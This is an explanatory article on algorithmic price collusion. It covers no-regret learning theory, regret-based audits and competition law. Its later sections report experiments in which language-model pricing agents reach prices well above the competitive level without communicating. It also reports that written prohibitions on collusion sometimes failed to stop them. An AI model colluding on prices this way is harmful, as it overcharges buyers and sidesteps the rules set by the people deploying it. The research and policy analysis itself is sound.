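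If every seller's swap regret vanishes, the overall pattern of prices approaches a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game, which in Bertrand competition means prices close to cost. In *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that when two sellers have equal costs and no swap regret, neither can earn more than one price step (0.01 in the example) per round in the long run. Two sellers with only low external regret can keep prices high, and in numerical calculations each could earn up to about 37% of a monopolist's profit.

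Chassang and Ortner (2023) proposed building a similar condition into the software. Sellers would have to attach a monitoring program, or "pricing wrapper", to their pricing algorithm so that the two together have low regret.

### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues asked what happens if one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the other doesn't. In their main example, the rival draws its price from the same fixed distribution in every round. It can't threaten the learner, because its prices don't depend on what the learner does.

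Suppose the rival's price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the learner charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − *p*, so it earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. This is highest at *p* = 0.5, because a lower price would bring more sales but not enough to make up for earning less on each. A no-regret learner therefore ends up charging about 0.5 and earning 0.25 a round. The rival undercuts it half of the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125 a round. Buyers pay an average of 0.375 for something that costs nothing to make.

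The rival can do better by drawing its price from another distribution, in which the chance of a price above *p* is 0.37/*p* for any *p* between 0.37 and 1. The learner then earns *p* × 0.37/*p* = 0.37 at every price in that range. The rival can make the highest of these prices slightly more profitable for the learner by charging nearly 1 a little more often. The learner then also charges nearly 1, the rival undercuts it about 63% of the time, and each earns about 0.37. Buyers pay an average of 2/*e*, or about 0.74, where *e* is about 2.718.

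Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed this figure numerically for games with up to 200 possible prices, but they have proved only much weaker bounds. They show that random pricing earns the rival at least 6/625 a round, or just under 0.01, and that if the rival earns *c* a round, the learner earns at least *c*²/8, or about 0.00001 when *c* is 6/625. These minimums don't shrink as the price steps get finer, whereas the competitive price falls towards zero. But they are far too small to show by themselves that buyers would pay anything close to the monopoly price.

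The bound on the learner's profit holds because the rival can't earn *c* on average unless it often charges at least *c*/2. The learner could make some of those sales by always charging *c*/2, and a no-regret learner does at least as well. So any strategy that earns the rival at least as much as random pricing profits both sellers at the buyers' expense.

If the learner has no swap regret and its rival draws prices from the best fixed distribution, neither seller has a reason to change its algorithm. The rival already earns its Stackelberg value, which is the most it can earn against this learner in the long run. The learner learns to best respond to the rival's distribution, and no other algorithm could do better against it in the long run. High prices can therefore last without threats even when each seller's algorithm is a best response to the other's, contrary to the view that they require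 threats or a failure to maximise profit.

With two mean-based learners, prices in this simple model fall to the competitive level. Once both have nearly stopped charging the highest price, the next highest becomes a poor choice, and so on down. But the average of past play changes slowly, so the proof allows a very long time for each step. With 20 possible prices, its bound on the number of rounds includes a factor of 20⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁸. Actual learners may be much faster, but the theorem puts no useful limit on how long buyers would have to wait.

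### Whether the rival would fail the audit

Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that the audit would catch the rival, and the rival's regret in both examples supports this. When the learner charges 0.50, a rival that always charged 0.49 would earn 0.49 a round instead of 0.125. In the example where buyers pay 0.74, the rival's regret is even larger, at about 0.6 a round. With enough data, both sellers would fail the audit at any reasonable threshold.

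The reply works if the audit is compulsory for both sellers. If it is voluntary, one seller's compliance gives the other a good reason not to comply, and the compliant seller has little reason to complain because it profits too. Maiti and colleagues proved that one seller with no swap regret doesn't always bring prices down, even if its only competitor has no external regret. In the Bertrand model with equal costs and three or more sellers, two sellers with no swap regret are enough.

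A compulsory audit would also fail some sellers who have no plan to raise prices. Hartline acknowledges that an auditor can't tell a seller who charges a high price to lead others upwards from one who charges it out of ignorance. Hartline, Wang and Zhang answer that good algorithms are easy to get, so a profit-seeking firm has no sound reason to use one that fails the audit. This argument is fairly convincing for large online sellers, but less so for a small shop that rarely changes its prices.

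Uncertainty about costs creates the opposite problem, in which a program passes the test when it should fail. Hartline, Wang and Zhang had two Q-learning programs, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, compete for a million rounds. In most of the 100 runs, prices settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the sellers' best equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the true cost of 0.1, one program's estimated regret was about 0.012, above an example threshold of 0.006. But at an assumed cost of 0.3 it was only 0.003, so an auditor who considered that cost plausible would have let the program pass. Investigators could resolve this uncertainty by examining the firm's actual costs, and companies that supply pricing software could record the costs their clients enter.

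That comparison left out the margin for sampling error. With the margin included, a million rounds would be far too few for any seller to pass under the audit's own formula, because the programs experimented in only 1% of rounds.

### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), language models are more plausible as real pricing agents because they can start from written instructions. Fish and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating.

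Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether differences between sellers prevent this. They used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied how far ahead each agent's instructions told it to plan, how much it could see of its competitor's past prices, and what it was competing against:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
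| Patient model and short-sighted model | 10% |
| Models with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Patient model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Patient model and frozen Q-learner | 2% |
| Larger and smaller patient models | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Differences between the pricing agents in aims, data and learning rule lowered prices, but differences in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues conclude that a Q-learning competitor prevents sustained collusion, although prices were still 8% too high when the Q-learner kept learning.

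Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed models from different companies in markets with four sellers. Lee used each company's cheapest model with little or no reasoning, so the results may not hold for stronger ones. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and these are averages over the last 50:

| Market | Share of the possible gain from collusion | Price |
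|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers earned less than competitive sellers would have, but only because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers. A regulator who looked only at profits might have mistaken their low profits for a sign of competition.

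Mixing models from different companies did not reliably help buyers. Across all the mixed markets, sellers captured 31% of the possible gain, compared with 40% when all four used the same model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Buyers did much better in the market with one of each model, but that result is also not statistically significant after correction for the seven mixtures Lee tested. Gemini tended to pull prices up, yet it earned less than its Claude and DeepSeek competitors, which charged slightly lower prices.

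The sellers in these markets also rarely punished undercutting once prices had settled. After round 30, when a competitor newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude sellers only 18%. The audit would probably still catch sellers like these, because each earned 0.20 a round at the monopoly price but could have earned 0.34 by charging 1.50 while the others kept their prices unchanged.

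Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Keppo and colleagues take this as a sign that collusion may require similar sellers. That is possible, but Assad and colleagues did not compare markets where the firms' software was similar with markets where it differed.

### What competition law covers

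American law generally treats collusion as illegal only if the sellers have agreed to it, and the agreement usually has to involve communication. Firms that keep prices high just by anticipating each other's reactions do not violate the Sherman Act, the main federal law against restraints of trade. One practical reason is that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react, as Judge Breyer observed in a 1988 case that Hartline, Long and Zhang quote.

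Enforcement has therefore focused on shared information. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents. San Francisco went further that year and banned automated rent-setting. Hartline, Wang and Zhang criticise the ban because it also excludes programs that would increase competition. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the government's theory in the RealPage case, but their experiment used competitors' past prices, which anyone can see in many markets.

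The sellers in Lee's experiment had no way to communicate, so a rule that requires an agreement would be hard to apply to them. Hartline, Wang and Zhang would make failing the audit an offence, with no need to prove an agreement or harm to buyers. They would leave disputes about a firm's true costs to a fuller investigation of its market.

A simpler rule would require firms to instruct their models not to collude, but the evidence on this is mixed. Keppo and colleagues report that such instructions changed GPT-5-mini's behaviour. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found that a written prohibition did not reduce collusion between language models choosing how much to produce, while outside enforcement did.
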